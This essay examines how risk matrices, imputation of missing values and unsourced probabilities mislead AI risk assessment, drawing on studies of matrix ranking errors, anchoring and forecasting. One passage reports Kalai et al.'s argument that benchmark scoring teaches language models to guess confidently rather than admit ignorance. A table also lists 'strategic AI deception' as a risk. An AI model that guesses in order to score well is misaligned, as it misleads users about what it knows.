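Cox's most alarming result concerns risks whose likelihood falls as their impact rises. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes the example, in which frequency = z − severity. Setting z to 0.75 in the two-by-two grid gives these results.

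| Severity | Frequency | Colour | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |

The product of frequency and severity is largest where the two are equal, but the matrix rates those risks low. Towards either end of the line, one value passes 0.5, which raises the rating to medium, but the other value shrinks so much that the product falls. Whenever the matrix distinguishes two of these risks, it ranks them the wrong way round, so it does worse than a coin toss, which would be right half the time.

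Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative correlation to be common, because people work hardest to prevent the worst hazards and so make them rare. The same is plausible for AI, since chatbots make small mistakes every day, while large disasters are rare or have never happened. Negative correlation can make a matrix worse than random, depending on the shape of the relationship and where the cell edges fall, so it is a reason to test a matrix against some known risks before using it.

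### How the numbering changes the order

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel studied how oil and gas companies design these scales. They took a published example of three things that can go wrong while drilling a well and scored it twice, first with 6 as the worst rank on both scales, then with 1 as the worst, so that the lowest score had top priority. Some companies use the second numbering, which appeared in 5 of the 30 industry papers they reviewed.

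| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (1st) | 2 × 3 = 6 (2nd) | $1.2 million |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (2nd) | 4 × 2 = 8 (3rd) | $1.25 million |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (3rd) | 5 × 1 = 5 (1st) | $2.5 million |

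(The expected losses use the middle of each range, and the researchers' assumption of $50 million for a blowout.)

Reversing the numbering alone moves a blowout from last place to first. When two pairs of numbers have the same sum, the pair that is closer together has the larger product. For example, 3 and 5 add up to 8, as do 2 and 6, but their products are 15 and 12. A rare catastrophe has an uneven pair of ranks, so its product is small. A small product means low priority on a scale where 6 is worst, but high priority on a scale where 1 is worst.

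The same thing happens to risks A and B. With the Register's bands, B scores 16 and A scores 15, so B narrowly has priority. If 1 is the worst rank, A scores 1 × 3 = 3 and B scores 2 × 2 = 4. The lower score is now the worse one, so A has priority again.

A company's priorities depend on a numbering convention that nobody chose for its effect on priorities. Nobody sees the order flip, because the company picks one direction and keeps to it.

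Thomas and colleagues also varied the width of the bands. They kept the lowest probability band at 1% or less and made each upper limit n times the one below. No standard specifies the value of n. With 6 as the worst rank, the well-control problem came first when n was 2.15, but the loss of drilling fluid came first when n was 2.25. The order changed because one boundary moved from 9.9% to 11.4%, which put the well-control problem, with its 10% probability, in a lower band.

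Their last measure, the *lie factor*, compares the relative change in a real quantity with that in its rank. In the drilling example, going from consequence rank 3 to rank 4 raises the typical loss from $625,000 to $3 million, an increase of 380%, while the rank rises by 33%. The lie factor is therefore 3.8 / 0.333, or 11.4. The step from level 3 to level 4 in the MIT-led rubric's financial column has a lie factor of about 300. The mismatch distorts any average or product of the levels, but does no harm while people use them only as labels.

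### Adding ranks

If a table must combine ranks with arithmetic, addition is usually better than multiplication, provided that each band is a fixed multiple of the one below. On such a scale the rank rises with the logarithm of the quantity, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

log(probability × loss) = log(probability) + log(loss)

Each likelihood band in the Register is five times higher than the last, and each financial level in the MIT-led rubric, up to level 4, is 100 times higher. Since 100 is about 5 to the power 2.9, one financial level should count as much as 2.9 likelihood levels. The score is then likelihood + 2.9 × impact, which gives A 13.7 and B 15.6. B still ranks higher if its probability drops to 4%, and reversing the numbering doesn't change the order.

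Without the weight, A and B tie at 8. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army matrix that weights consequence by 0.6 and likelihood by 0.4. Wall describes the scores as weighted products, but the printed numbers are weighted sums. Weighting a product would multiply every score by 0.24 and leave their order unchanged.

Krisper describes a vehicle safety standard that also adds ranks, in this case for severity, exposure and the driver's ability to control the situation, and objects that adding ordinal ranks is no more valid than multiplying them. This is correct when the levels are only words, but the objection is weaker when the bands grow by a known factor, because the ranks then carry information about size. No formula can make up for what the template's bands leave out, though. B's weighted sum is 12.6, below A's 13.7, because the bands don't show that 8% is far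 more than one in a million.

### Compression in AI ratings

Cox calls this loss *range compression*, meaning that very different risks get the same rating. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) gives an example from the oil industry, where a scale with a top level of "over $20 million" puts a $20 million loss in the same category as a $50 billion one.

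Rounding would also hide a difference in the MIT-led ratings of AI risks. False information and dangerous capabilities had mean severities of 3.44 and 3.49, so both would round to 3 in a matrix, although their probabilities of catastrophe were 12.8% and 21.5%.

A mean impact rating can hide the chance of catastrophe. In an invented example, two experts each divide 100 points among five impact levels, where level 5 is catastrophe. The first puts 50 points on level 3 and 50 on level 4, which gives a mean of 3.5 and no chance of catastrophe. The second puts 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 points on levels 1 to 5, which also gives a mean of 3.5 but a 30% chance of catastrophe. Someone deciding whether to prepare for a disaster needs to know that chance, and can't work it out from the mean.

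The two percentages alone make the gap look more certain than it is, because their 95% intervals overlap slightly and partly different groups of experts rated the two risks. But if a table showed only the means, readers would have no reason to suspect a gap.

Compression can also hide progress. In the experts' scenario with pragmatic safeguards, the probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities nearly halved, but its mean severity fell by at most about half a level. A government that tracked only a rounded level might conclude that its safeguards had barely worked.

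### The blood-transfusion test

Most of the case against matrices rests on mathematics and constructed examples. Vatanpour and colleagues tested whether the problem appears with real data, using infections from contaminated blood in Canada between 1987 and 1996. Their 12 hazards ranged from HIV, which was extremely rare among donors, to the Epstein-Barr virus, which 90% of donors carried. Frequency and severity were negatively correlated (−0.81), and Cox had warned that a matrix could do worse than chance under that condition.

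They gave each infection a severity value from 10 to 100,000, multiplied it by the frequency, and compared the result with the infection's colour in a matrix based on NHS criteria. The colours followed the order of the risk values. For example, the Epstein-Barr virus had a value of 90 and was rated medium, while no low-rated infection was above 3. But the colours compressed the values severely, with the low category covering a thousandfold range, from 0.003 to 3.

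The researchers produced an error only by adding invented hazards. They fitted a curve to the real data and generated four points in a gap with no observations. The matrix rated two of these points medium, although their risk values, 0.21 and 0.5, were lower than the value of 3 for a real virus that it rated low.

This result mildly supports matrices, but it covers only 12 hazards. The severity values were the researchers' own judgements, so each "actual" risk was also partly an estimate. The bands may also have helped, because both scales were logarithmic. On logarithmic axes, equal-risk curves become straight diagonal lines, which a colour scheme can follow much more closely than the curves in Cox's example. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that people should keep using matrices to "inform, but not drive" decisions.

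### The case for keeping matrices

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts Cox's mathematics but thinks it doesn't address the purpose of a matrix, which is to help a team with a long list of risks find the ones that deserve attention first. Whether a risk ranks third or fourth rarely matters. Discussing a risk can also be more useful than the rating itself. In one of Talbot's examples, a team rates the chance of someone slipping on water from a leaking kitchen pipe as "unlikely", then checks the records and finds more than seven such accidents in ten years. The risk goes up one level, from very low to low. The example also shows why a rating shouldn't decide spending, because calling a plumber is so cheap that the team should do it even though the risk is still low.

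Talbot responds to the complaint about poor resolution by arguing that lists of several hundred risks usually shrink to 30 to 50 once someone merges the duplicates, and that hardly anyone uses the two-by-two grids in Cox's examples. Those are fair points, although the ranking errors also occur in larger grids. Talbot's own matrix adds the ranks, and he incorrectly says that multiplying them would give the same priorities. Ranks of 5 and 1 score higher than ranks of 2 and 3 when added (6 to 5) but lower when multiplied (5 to 6).

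His strongest argument is that most of the flaws appear only when people use a matrix on its own, without clear definitions of the risk and the levels or any estimate of what a safeguard would cost and achieve. Many organisations use it that way. All 30 papers that Thomas and colleagues reviewed broke at least one of Cox's rules, and they knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

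According to Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), simple linear scoring models can beat intuition when people test their predictions against reality. An agency could test its risk ratings for a chatbot within a year by comparing them with the complaints it received. Nobody can test ratings of AI catastrophes against reality, so people need another reason to trust a matrix that ranks them, for example that it correctly orders invented risks with known expected losses.

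### Distributions and loss-exceedance curves

The main alternative is to keep the numbers instead of converting them to ranks. Krisper recommends giving each input a range or a probability distribution, then running a *Monte Carlo simulation*. In this simulation, a computer draws random values from those distributions thousands of times and records the loss each time. The results form a *loss-exceedance curve*, which shows the probability of losing more than any given amount of money.

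Risks A and B have such simple distributions that no simulation is necessary. This table assumes that they are independent.

| Probability of losing more than | Risk A | Risk B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 95% | 8% | 95.4% |
| $10 million | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| $1 billion | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| $10 billion | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A decision-maker can draw a second curve for the losses they are willing to accept. If the department tolerates a 10% chance of losing more than $10 million but only a 1% chance of losing more than $1 billion, A is acceptable and B is not. The last column adds the risks together, which a matrix can't do. The international standard on risk assessment techniques, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, warns of this limit, which means that no number of low risks in a matrix makes a medium one.

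This takes far more work. Wall's example is a 20-year assessment of earthquake damage. Geologists supply the average number and size of earthquakes, engineers and insurers supply a model of the damage at each size, and an analyst combines them in a simulation. AI has no comparable record of past events, so many of the inputs have to come from experts, as in SaferAI's work on cyber attacks. If the experts are guessing, the curve will look precise but still be wrong, though readers can challenge each input separately.

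AI companies could take a smaller step and state how much risk they would tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on whether they express this in numbers, either as a scenario with a probability or as a quantity of harm multiplied by a probability. One framework scored 0% on both counts because it referred only to "severe harm" and did not define it. A company could write "at most a 1% chance per year of an accident that kills more than 100 people" without running a simulation, although showing that a model meets that limit would be much harder.

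Wall argues that risk depends on how the decision-maker feels about each outcome as well as on the distribution of outcomes, and adds a function to represent those feelings. In the earthquake example, the decision-maker regards a total cost of 20 as normal and dislikes overruns much more than they like savings. A cost 10 above normal counts as −25, and a cost 10 below counts as +6. The average of these values over the whole distribution is −8.4, so this person sees a significant risk and looks for ways to reduce it. Someone whose normal cost was above 27.8 would get a positive average from the same simulation and do nothing.

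## What happens when an empty cell is filled with a number

Every rule for combining likelihood and impact needs both ratings, so a row with only one has no score until someone supplies the other. Suppose the agency with the social security chatbot has rated three risks for both and a fourth only for impact, on scales from 1 to 5 (the ratings are invented).

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
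|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives the wrong opening hours | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Users see parts of other people's conversations | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Wrong answers cost people their payments | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| An attacker secretly alters the chatbot and steals claimants' identities | ? | 5 | ? |

Nobody at the agency has data on the fourth risk. The agency could still fill the cell in several ways, most of them for reasons that sound sensible.

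| Filling rule | Likelihood | Score | Place out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it blank in a spreadsheet, which multiplies a blank as zero | 0 | 0 | Last |
| "It has never happened here" | 1 | 5 | Last |
| "We don't know, so take the middle" | 3 | 15 | Second |
| Average of the other three | 3.67 | 18.3 | First |
| "Assume the worst" | 5 | 25 | First |

The fourth risk moves from last place to first solely because of the rule used to fill the empty cell, since nobody has learned anything new about attackers. Its score passes 16 once the likelihood exceeds 3.2, so an official choosing between a 3 and a 4 is deciding whether the agency works on this risk first.

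The average comes from data about other risks (opening hours, leaked conversations and missed payments), although using data makes it look like the most objective choice. A more sophisticated rule isn't necessarily better. An analyst might expect likelihood to fall as impact rises, fit a straight line to the three complete rows and read off a likelihood of 3.25 for a risk with impact 5. The resulting score of 16.25 would put the fourth risk first by a quarter of a point. Three rows are far too few to support that line, but the calculation would make the score look better founded than it is.

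### Why the cell is empty

Filling empty cells by rule, which statisticians call *imputation*, works well in some tables. Whether it works depends mostly on why the values are missing. The statistician Donald Rubin explained this in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), where he treated the absence of a value as an event with its own probability.

If a damaged file wipes out ratings regardless of what they were, the values are *missing completely at random*, and the surviving ones are a fair sample. A weaker condition, *missing at random*, is often enough:

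P(missing | all values) = P(missing | recorded values)

Values are *missing at random* if, once we account for what the table records, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. For example, large agencies may report errors less often than small ones, but a large agency with many errors is as likely to report as a large agency with few. If this condition fails, the values are *missing not at random*. For instance, the large agencies with the most errors might be the least likely to report them.

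Suppose 100 agencies run similar chatbots. The 50 small agencies each have 10 harmful errors a year. Of the 50 large ones, 25 have 20 errors each and 25 have 80 each. The true average is 30 errors per agency, but only half of the agencies report.

| Who reports | Average of the reports | Average after filling each blank with the mean for agencies of that size |
|---|---|---|
| A fair sample of 25 small and 25 large agencies | 30 | 30 |
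| 40 small agencies and a fair sample of 10 large ones | 18 | 30 |
| 40 small agencies and 10 large ones, all with 20 errors | 12 | 15 |

In the second row, filling by size fully corrects the average. In the third row it hardly helps, because the large agencies that report are the best ones. An analyst who has only those 50 reports can't discover this, since no report contains the number 80. People have to judge from how the gaps arose whether values are missing at random, because the recorded data can't prove it either way.

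Filling every blank with one value also makes the result look more certain than it is. In the third row, the usual 95% margin of error on the 50 reports is about ±1.1 errors. If the analyst fills the other 50 cells with the average of 12, the margin shrinks to about half that, even though nobody has collected new data. This happens because the formula counts 100 agencies instead of 50, and half of the values now equal the average exactly. The true figure of 30 is far outside both margins.

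Rubin later proposed *multiple imputation* to deal with the false certainty. The analyst fills the gap several times with different plausible values, repeats the calculation for each, and adds the disagreement between the results to the ordinary uncertainty:

T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

T is the total variance, W is the average variance within the completed tables, B is the variance between their results, and m is the number of fills. If the agency fills the fourth likelihood with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn, the scores are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Their mean is 15 and B is 62.5. If we treat the impact rating as certain, W is zero, so T is 75 and the standard deviation is about 8.7. The other three scores span only 8 points, so a score of 15 is almost no help in ranking the fourth risk against them.

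Even this calculation assumes that all five levels are equally plausible. A survey statistician can draw plausible values from thousands of complete answers, but the agency has only three, and they are about other subjects.

### Harms that nobody reports

Many cells for AI harms are empty for reasons connected with the missing value, which is the case that imputation handles worst.

Some harms are too new to have a record. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal notes that terrorism has caused enough deaths to show a trend, while AI has caused too few. If someone could fit a trend line to AI deaths, it would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe today's systems, and the worry is about those of later decades.

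Companies may keep other harms secret. A supplier whose chatbot has leaked thousands of records has more reason to withhold its figures than one that has had no leaks, so the average of the reported figures is probably too low.

Some victims also don't notice that they've been harmed. If the chatbot wrongly tells people that they don't qualify for a benefit, many will never apply or complain. If one victim in 50 works out what happened and complains, 20 complaints represent 1,000 victims.

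Officials can't tell from an empty cell whether a harm is extremely rare or has gone undetected, so they can't assume the worst. An agency may have no data on identity theft because no attacker has tried it, or because a successful attacker left no trace. The first explanation suggests filling the cell with a 1, and the second suggests a much higher number.

### A wiki that fills its cells

People used to leave cells empty partly because filling them took effort. Language models have made it much easier, as the Longterm Wiki, a website about AI and the long-term future, shows. Its maker describes it as an early experiment written fully by language models, at a cost of about $3 to $6 for a basic page.

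Longterm Wiki's page *Risk Activation Timeline Model* gives probabilities that nine AI risks will have become active by certain years. These are four of them.

| Risk | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful uplift for bioweapons | 25% | 50% | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Cyber attacks run by AI alone | 40% | 75% | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Strategic AI deception | 5% | 20% | 45% | 70% | 85% |
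| Misalignment of superintelligent AI | Under 1% | 3% | 15% | 35% | 55% |

"Uplift" means help that AI gives to someone trying to build a weapon. The page lists the kinds of evidence behind its view of progress, such as technical benchmarks and expert surveys, but it doesn't give a source for any number in the probability table or a calculation linking the evidence to the numbers. The table also doesn't define "meaningful" uplift, so even though 2025 is over, nobody can check whether the event with a 25% probability happened.

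The figures also have an odd pattern. If the uplift hasn't arrived by 2025, they imply that its yearly chance of arriving is about 18% until 2027, 16% until 2030 and 13% until 2035, before rising to 20%. The simplest explanation is that each cell contains a round number that seemed about right, though there could be a reason for a dip in the early 2030s that the page doesn't give.

Another table on the page has an "Expert Confidence" column, with entries such as "Low (50% within range)". The page names no experts or survey as the source of these entries, though they look like survey results. Some of the references are also wrong. The page credits *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* to an Anthropic team, but the link it gives lists Shevlane, Farquhar, Garfinkel and others as the authors. A reference labelled "AI timelines and capabilities" leads to a paper by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

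The site's maker is open about much of this, and has warned that a percentage without a citation might well be a guess by Anthropic's model Claude. The site is an experiment, and it would be unfair to judge it as if it were a government register. Its pages also have status panels that count footnotes and references against a target, which more established publications could usefully copy. But the warning about guesses isn't next to the probability table, and the page's limitations section mentions "expert overconfidence", which would lead most readers to assume that experts supplied the numbers.

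The site's instructions help explain why the cells are full. Longterm Wiki's *Model Style Guide* requires every page that models a risk to say how big the problem is, and its template has a space for the "share of total AI risk". As an example of good practice, the guide offers the claim that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, represents about 5–15% of near-term AI risk. It's hard to say what this is a percentage of. The guide also gives good advice, such as to look for base rates, give low, central and high estimates, and define the ends of a scale before using it. It even accepts a finding as vague as "10–60%". But the template for magnitude has no option for "unknown", so people who fill it in will usually give a number.

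Language models may be especially likely to fill an empty cell with a guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that common tests teach models to guess. If a right answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while "I don't know" always scores 0. A person filling in a form for an impatient manager has much the same incentive to guess.

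### How a guess gains authority

People find it difficult to ignore a number once they have seen it, so an invented number can do harm even if everyone treats it as a placeholder. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't remove the effect, which psychologists call *anchoring*.

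The participants had watched the wheel spin, so they had good reason to ignore the number it landed on. Readers who see a percentage in a professional-looking table have much less warning that it may be arbitrary. However, the experiment used a trivia question, and specialists who know a subject well may be less affected.

Anchoring can also create false agreement. Suppose two raters would give probabilities of 1% and 40% on their own, but both first see a published figure of 50% and settle halfway between it and their own view. Their ratings are now 25.5% and 45%. Someone comparing these ratings would conclude that the raters roughly agree and that the published figure was a little high.

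The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, worry about a similar problem in forecasting tournaments. One way to score forecasts about the distant future is to reward people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Now that the medians from the 2022 tournament on existential risk have been published, anyone entering a similar contest has an obvious starting number, and later forecasts could converge without any new evidence. No second tournament has tested this argument about incentives, but it is a reason to ask forecasters for their own numbers before showing them anyone else's.

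Copying does further damage, because caveats are longer than numbers and tend to be left out. The wiki page's table of uncertainties, for example, puts the bioweapons threshold anywhere from 2024 to 2035 and rates confidence as low. The summary at the top reduces this to "bioweapons 50% by 2027" and recommends spending $3–5 billion a year on the most urgent risks. The site's maker also suggests exploring the wiki through another language model, which would add another layer of summary. If a consultant then puts the 50% into a report and an official copies it into a register, the figure appears in three documents that seem to support each other but all rely on the same guess.

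A precise number seems more authoritative because a reader may assume that someone who writes "23%" has done more work than someone who writes "unlikely". Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into exact-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered herself an optimist about AI because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. They would call that view optimistic only if the figure were about a thousand times lower.

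A single figure can hide enormous uncertainty even when it comes from a real calculation. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates calculates a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, then warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 16%. The average is about 1.6%, which is 160 times too high in the first case and 10 times too low in the second.

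### Always give a range

Most AI risk tables would be nearly empty if every number needed a long record of past cases. Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who has written several books on measuring risk, thinks people give up on measuring risk far too early. In *How to Measure Risk with Limited and Messy Data*, he says the aim is to do better than alternatives such as risk matrices and unaided intuition, however limited the data seem. Analytics (2016) summarises his reasons as follows: someone has usually done something similar before, you have more data than you realise, and you need less than you think.

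FAIR Institute's *You DO Have Enough Data for a Quantitative Risk Analysis*, written for people who assess cyber risk, says you always have enough data. It recommends starting with an absurdly wide range, removing the highly unlikely values, using what you know to narrow the rest, and testing your confidence with an imaginary bet. Welfare Footprint's *Uncertainty Interval* suggests a similar method for estimating how common a disease is in a species nobody has surveyed.

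The agency could try this with its fourth risk. It starts with a range of 0 to 100% over two years. Anything above 50% seems absurd, because several similar agencies would surely have noticed an attack by now. An official finds that intruders altered the public websites of 2 of 60 comparable agencies in the past two years, or about 3%. Chatbots are a different target and some intrusions go unnoticed, so the official settles on 0.5% to 15%.

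For the bet, the official imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if the true rate among such agencies is in the range and winning $1,000 on a spinner that pays out 90% of the time. If the official prefers the spinner, the range is too narrow for 90% confidence. Amstat News (2026) points out that such a range should widen as a person becomes less sure.

On the National Risk Register's bands, 0.5% to 15% covers levels 2, 3 and 4. The fourth risk therefore scores 10, 15 or 20 and comes third, second or first. The evidence rules out last place but doesn't settle which of the other places it takes. A single "3" in the cell would have hidden this. Krisper makes the related complaint that ranked levels don't let raters record uncertainty that covers several levels, or a range they are sure of that is much narrower than one level.

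British practice suggests that decision-makers can cope with more than one number, although officials sometimes object that decision-makers want just one. The Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as fan charts of probabilities since 1996. According to VoxEU, British departments that propose legislation must give upper and lower bounds for its costs and benefits as well as a central estimate.

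People's ranges are usually too narrow, which weakens the method. Analytics (2014) reports that of more than 900 people who took part in training by Hubbard's firm, virtually all were extremely overconfident beforehand. The firm has an interest in showing that its training is necessary, but other cases point the same way. A contributor to *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) describes a rating service that asks tournament directors how strong they expect new players to be. To get a standard deviation, the service asked directors to imagine the best and worst players they expected, then divided the difference by six. This didn't work, but dividing by four did, which suggests that the directors had been leaving out the extremes.

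The rating service could correct its formula because it could compare its ratings with how the players later performed. An agency can likewise check its ranges for chatbot errors against the errors that occur, but nobody can check a range for human extinction this way. The case for always giving a range is therefore strongest for frequent, moderate harms, whose rows are already the easiest to fill.

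### When nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor focus on human extinction from AI, and think estimates of its probability are too unreliable to guide government policy. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar events, as motor insurers do, but no past event is much like extinction by AI. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones, but no comparable theory connects today's AI with human extinction. That leaves personal judgement, whose reliability depends on the forecaster.

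A forecaster's good track record doesn't help much, because exaggerating rare risks barely changes ordinary forecasting scores. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. The first always knows the true probability of an event. The second also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%, and so reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. How many forecasts would it take to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better score?

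If the floor is ε (here 1%) and true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ only on a fraction ε of events. On those events, the expected difference in the logarithmic score, a common measure, is also about ε, so the average difference over all events is about ε². Chance variation in the scores is much larger, and averaging it out takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or 100 million. With the Brier score, another common measure, it takes about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

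These figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the chance variation cancels out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough with either score. That is far fewer, but track records are still too short, since no forecaster has answered that many suitable questions.

The argument applies to only some empty cells. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI's economic effects and its performance on tests, because forecasters can build up a record on those. They don't ask anyone to stop publishing extinction forecasts, but they want each one to come with a clear account of the process and the evidence, and they praise the 2022 tournament for providing this. They also think a government that restricts what people may do with AI has a special duty to give reasons it can defend in public, whereas a company can bet its own money on a hunch.

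Narayanan and Kapoor go further than their argument supports when they conclude that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader objects in a comment under the essay that the uncertainty applies to both sides, and this seems right. If nobody can estimate the probability of extinction, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that a policy raises it. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this objection by arguing that the burden of proof belongs to those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't make the risk small.

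### The number behind a refusal

Other defenders of forecasting argue that refusing to give a number still implies one. If the agency leaves the fourth risk out of its ranking and spends its whole budget on the other three, it acts as if the fourth scored less than 8.

This argument is largely right, but we can learn less from a decision than it suggests. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would certainly prevent a loss of $100 million. An agency that cares only about expected loss should buy it if the probability of the loss is above 1%. If the agency declines, it may believe the probability is below 1%, or it may lack the money or legal power to buy the safeguard. Even if it has both, its refusal implies only that it thinks the probability is below 1%, which could mean 0.9% or one in a billion. To make such a decision, people need to judge only which side of a threshold the probability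 is on, and they can often do that when they couldn't defend a particular figure.

In his post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a different reason for using numbers. He argues that percentages are clearer than words like "unlikely". A space agency would plan differently for a 5% chance of reaching Mars by 2050 than for a 25% chance, but "unlikely" covers both. He adds that a probability isn't supposed to show how much the speaker knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a biased coin if you have no idea which way it is biased. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind the number can ask the speaker.

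Readers of a risk table may not be able to ask what a "50%" is based on, as they could in a conversation. The person who entered it may have left the agency, or it may have come from a language model that has no memory of producing it. The table therefore has to include whatever readers need to know about the evidence.

Alexander also says that someone with zero knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should give a probability of 50%. He adds that nobody is in that position, because we all know that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. Giving 50% would not work as a rule for filling cells. A probability of 50% is level 3 on the business template's bands and level 5 on the Register's, so the agency's fourth risk would score 15 with one and 25 with the other. And if an official split "catastrophe" into three kinds, only one of which could happen first, and knew nothing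 about any of them, the rule would give each a probability of 50%, for an impossible total of 150%.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event, but they object to using poorly supported probabilities to justify laws. In an interview in Clearer Thinking's *Measuring everything that matters* (2024), Hubbard defines measurement as "a quantitatively expressed reduction in uncertainty based on observation", so he doesn't count every number as a measurement.

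The last three words of that definition provide a practical test for a filled cell. The agency's 0.5–15% passes because an official looked at 60 similar agencies and would have given another range if 20 of them had suffered an attack. The wiki's 25%, 50% and 70% fail as they stand because the page doesn't connect them to any observation that could have changed them. The figures might still be accurate, but until somebody supplies evidence, a reader has no more reason to believe 50% than 20%.

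### Ignorance and chance in one number

The test is harder to apply to an expert's judgement about something unprecedented, which may combine a little evidence with a great deal of ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Lohn, a researcher at CSET, proposes asking about the two separately. Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. We could reasonably put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, since one of the three visible sides has one. But we know only that at least one of the six sides has a star and that as many as four could. Lohn calls 1/6 the *Belief* in a star and 4/6 its *Plausibility*.

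For an AI catastrophe, an expert would divide 100% between certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The usual single probability is then

p = C / (C + N)

which leaves out ignorance altogether. A probability of 25% could come from an expert with C = 25%, N = 75% and no ignorance, or from one with C = 0.1%, N = 0.3% and 99.6% ignorance. The first has a settled view that catastrophe is fairly improbable. The second has almost no evidence either way. In a table that records only the probability, their cells are identical.

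The difference matters when someone combines ratings. Suppose two independent experts say "15%" and "20%", and nobody asks them whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or evidence against a catastrophe. If they represent ignorance, both experts have some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, and the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If they represent evidence against a catastrophe, the standard rule gives (0.15 × 0.20) / (0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80), or about 4%, roughly an eighth as much.

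Lohn admits that experts would still be putting numbers on things they can't know, and that different rules for combining the answers can give strange results. An expert who invents a probability can also invent a figure for ignorance. The simplest version of the proposal avoids some of these problems by asking two questions in addition to the usual one, namely how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. For the agency's fourth risk, the answers might be "two attacks on similar agencies' websites" and "no known attack on a chatbot, but nobody has looked for one". Those answers show an official what to investigate next, which a number from 1 to 5 would not.

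## Marking missing data and deciding without it

An agency that has no likelihood rating for a risk can write the reason in the cell instead of a number. Readers can then tell what work is needed to fill the gap. An official can fill in an overlooked cell in an afternoon, but may need a lawyer to get data that a supplier keeps secret.

### Five flags

Five flags cover most of the gaps in an AI risk table.

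| Flag | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Not assessed | Nobody has checked whether the chatbot makes more mistakes in Vietnamese than in English | Give someone the job and a deadline |
| No evidence exists | Officials looked for attacks that secretly alter government chatbots and found no studies or reports | Pay for a test attack |
| Evidence withheld | The supplier has records of leaked conversations but won't share them | Make access a condition of the contract |
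| Scale does not fit | A rater has to judge harm to AI systems on a scale written for harm to people | Change the scale, or rate the risk separately |
| Raters disagree too widely | Half of a panel puts a risk at 1% and the other half at 40% | Publish both figures and find out what each half assumes |

Anyone who uses the flag for no evidence should note where they looked and when, because it is hard to prove that no evidence exists. The flag for disagreement needs a rule set in advance. For example, it could apply when the middle half of the answers covers more than two levels. Without such a rule, an official could use the flag to remove an inconvenient rating. Confidence ratings are separate from these flags and go beside a number that someone was able to give.

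### Unknown, zero and low

A likelihood of zero means the harm can't happen, and "low" means someone has judged it improbable. "Unknown" means neither, so the table has to mark it differently from both.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) handles this well. The researchers searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies and recorded which of the 24 AI risks in the MIT-led expert study each company acknowledged. One table groups the companies by how vulnerable experts thought their sectors were to each risk, and it keeps separate three entries that a careless designer might have merged.

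| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | The group has at least ten companies, and none acknowledged the risk |
| 0%* | The group has fewer than ten companies, and none acknowledged the risk |
| Dash | The group has no companies |

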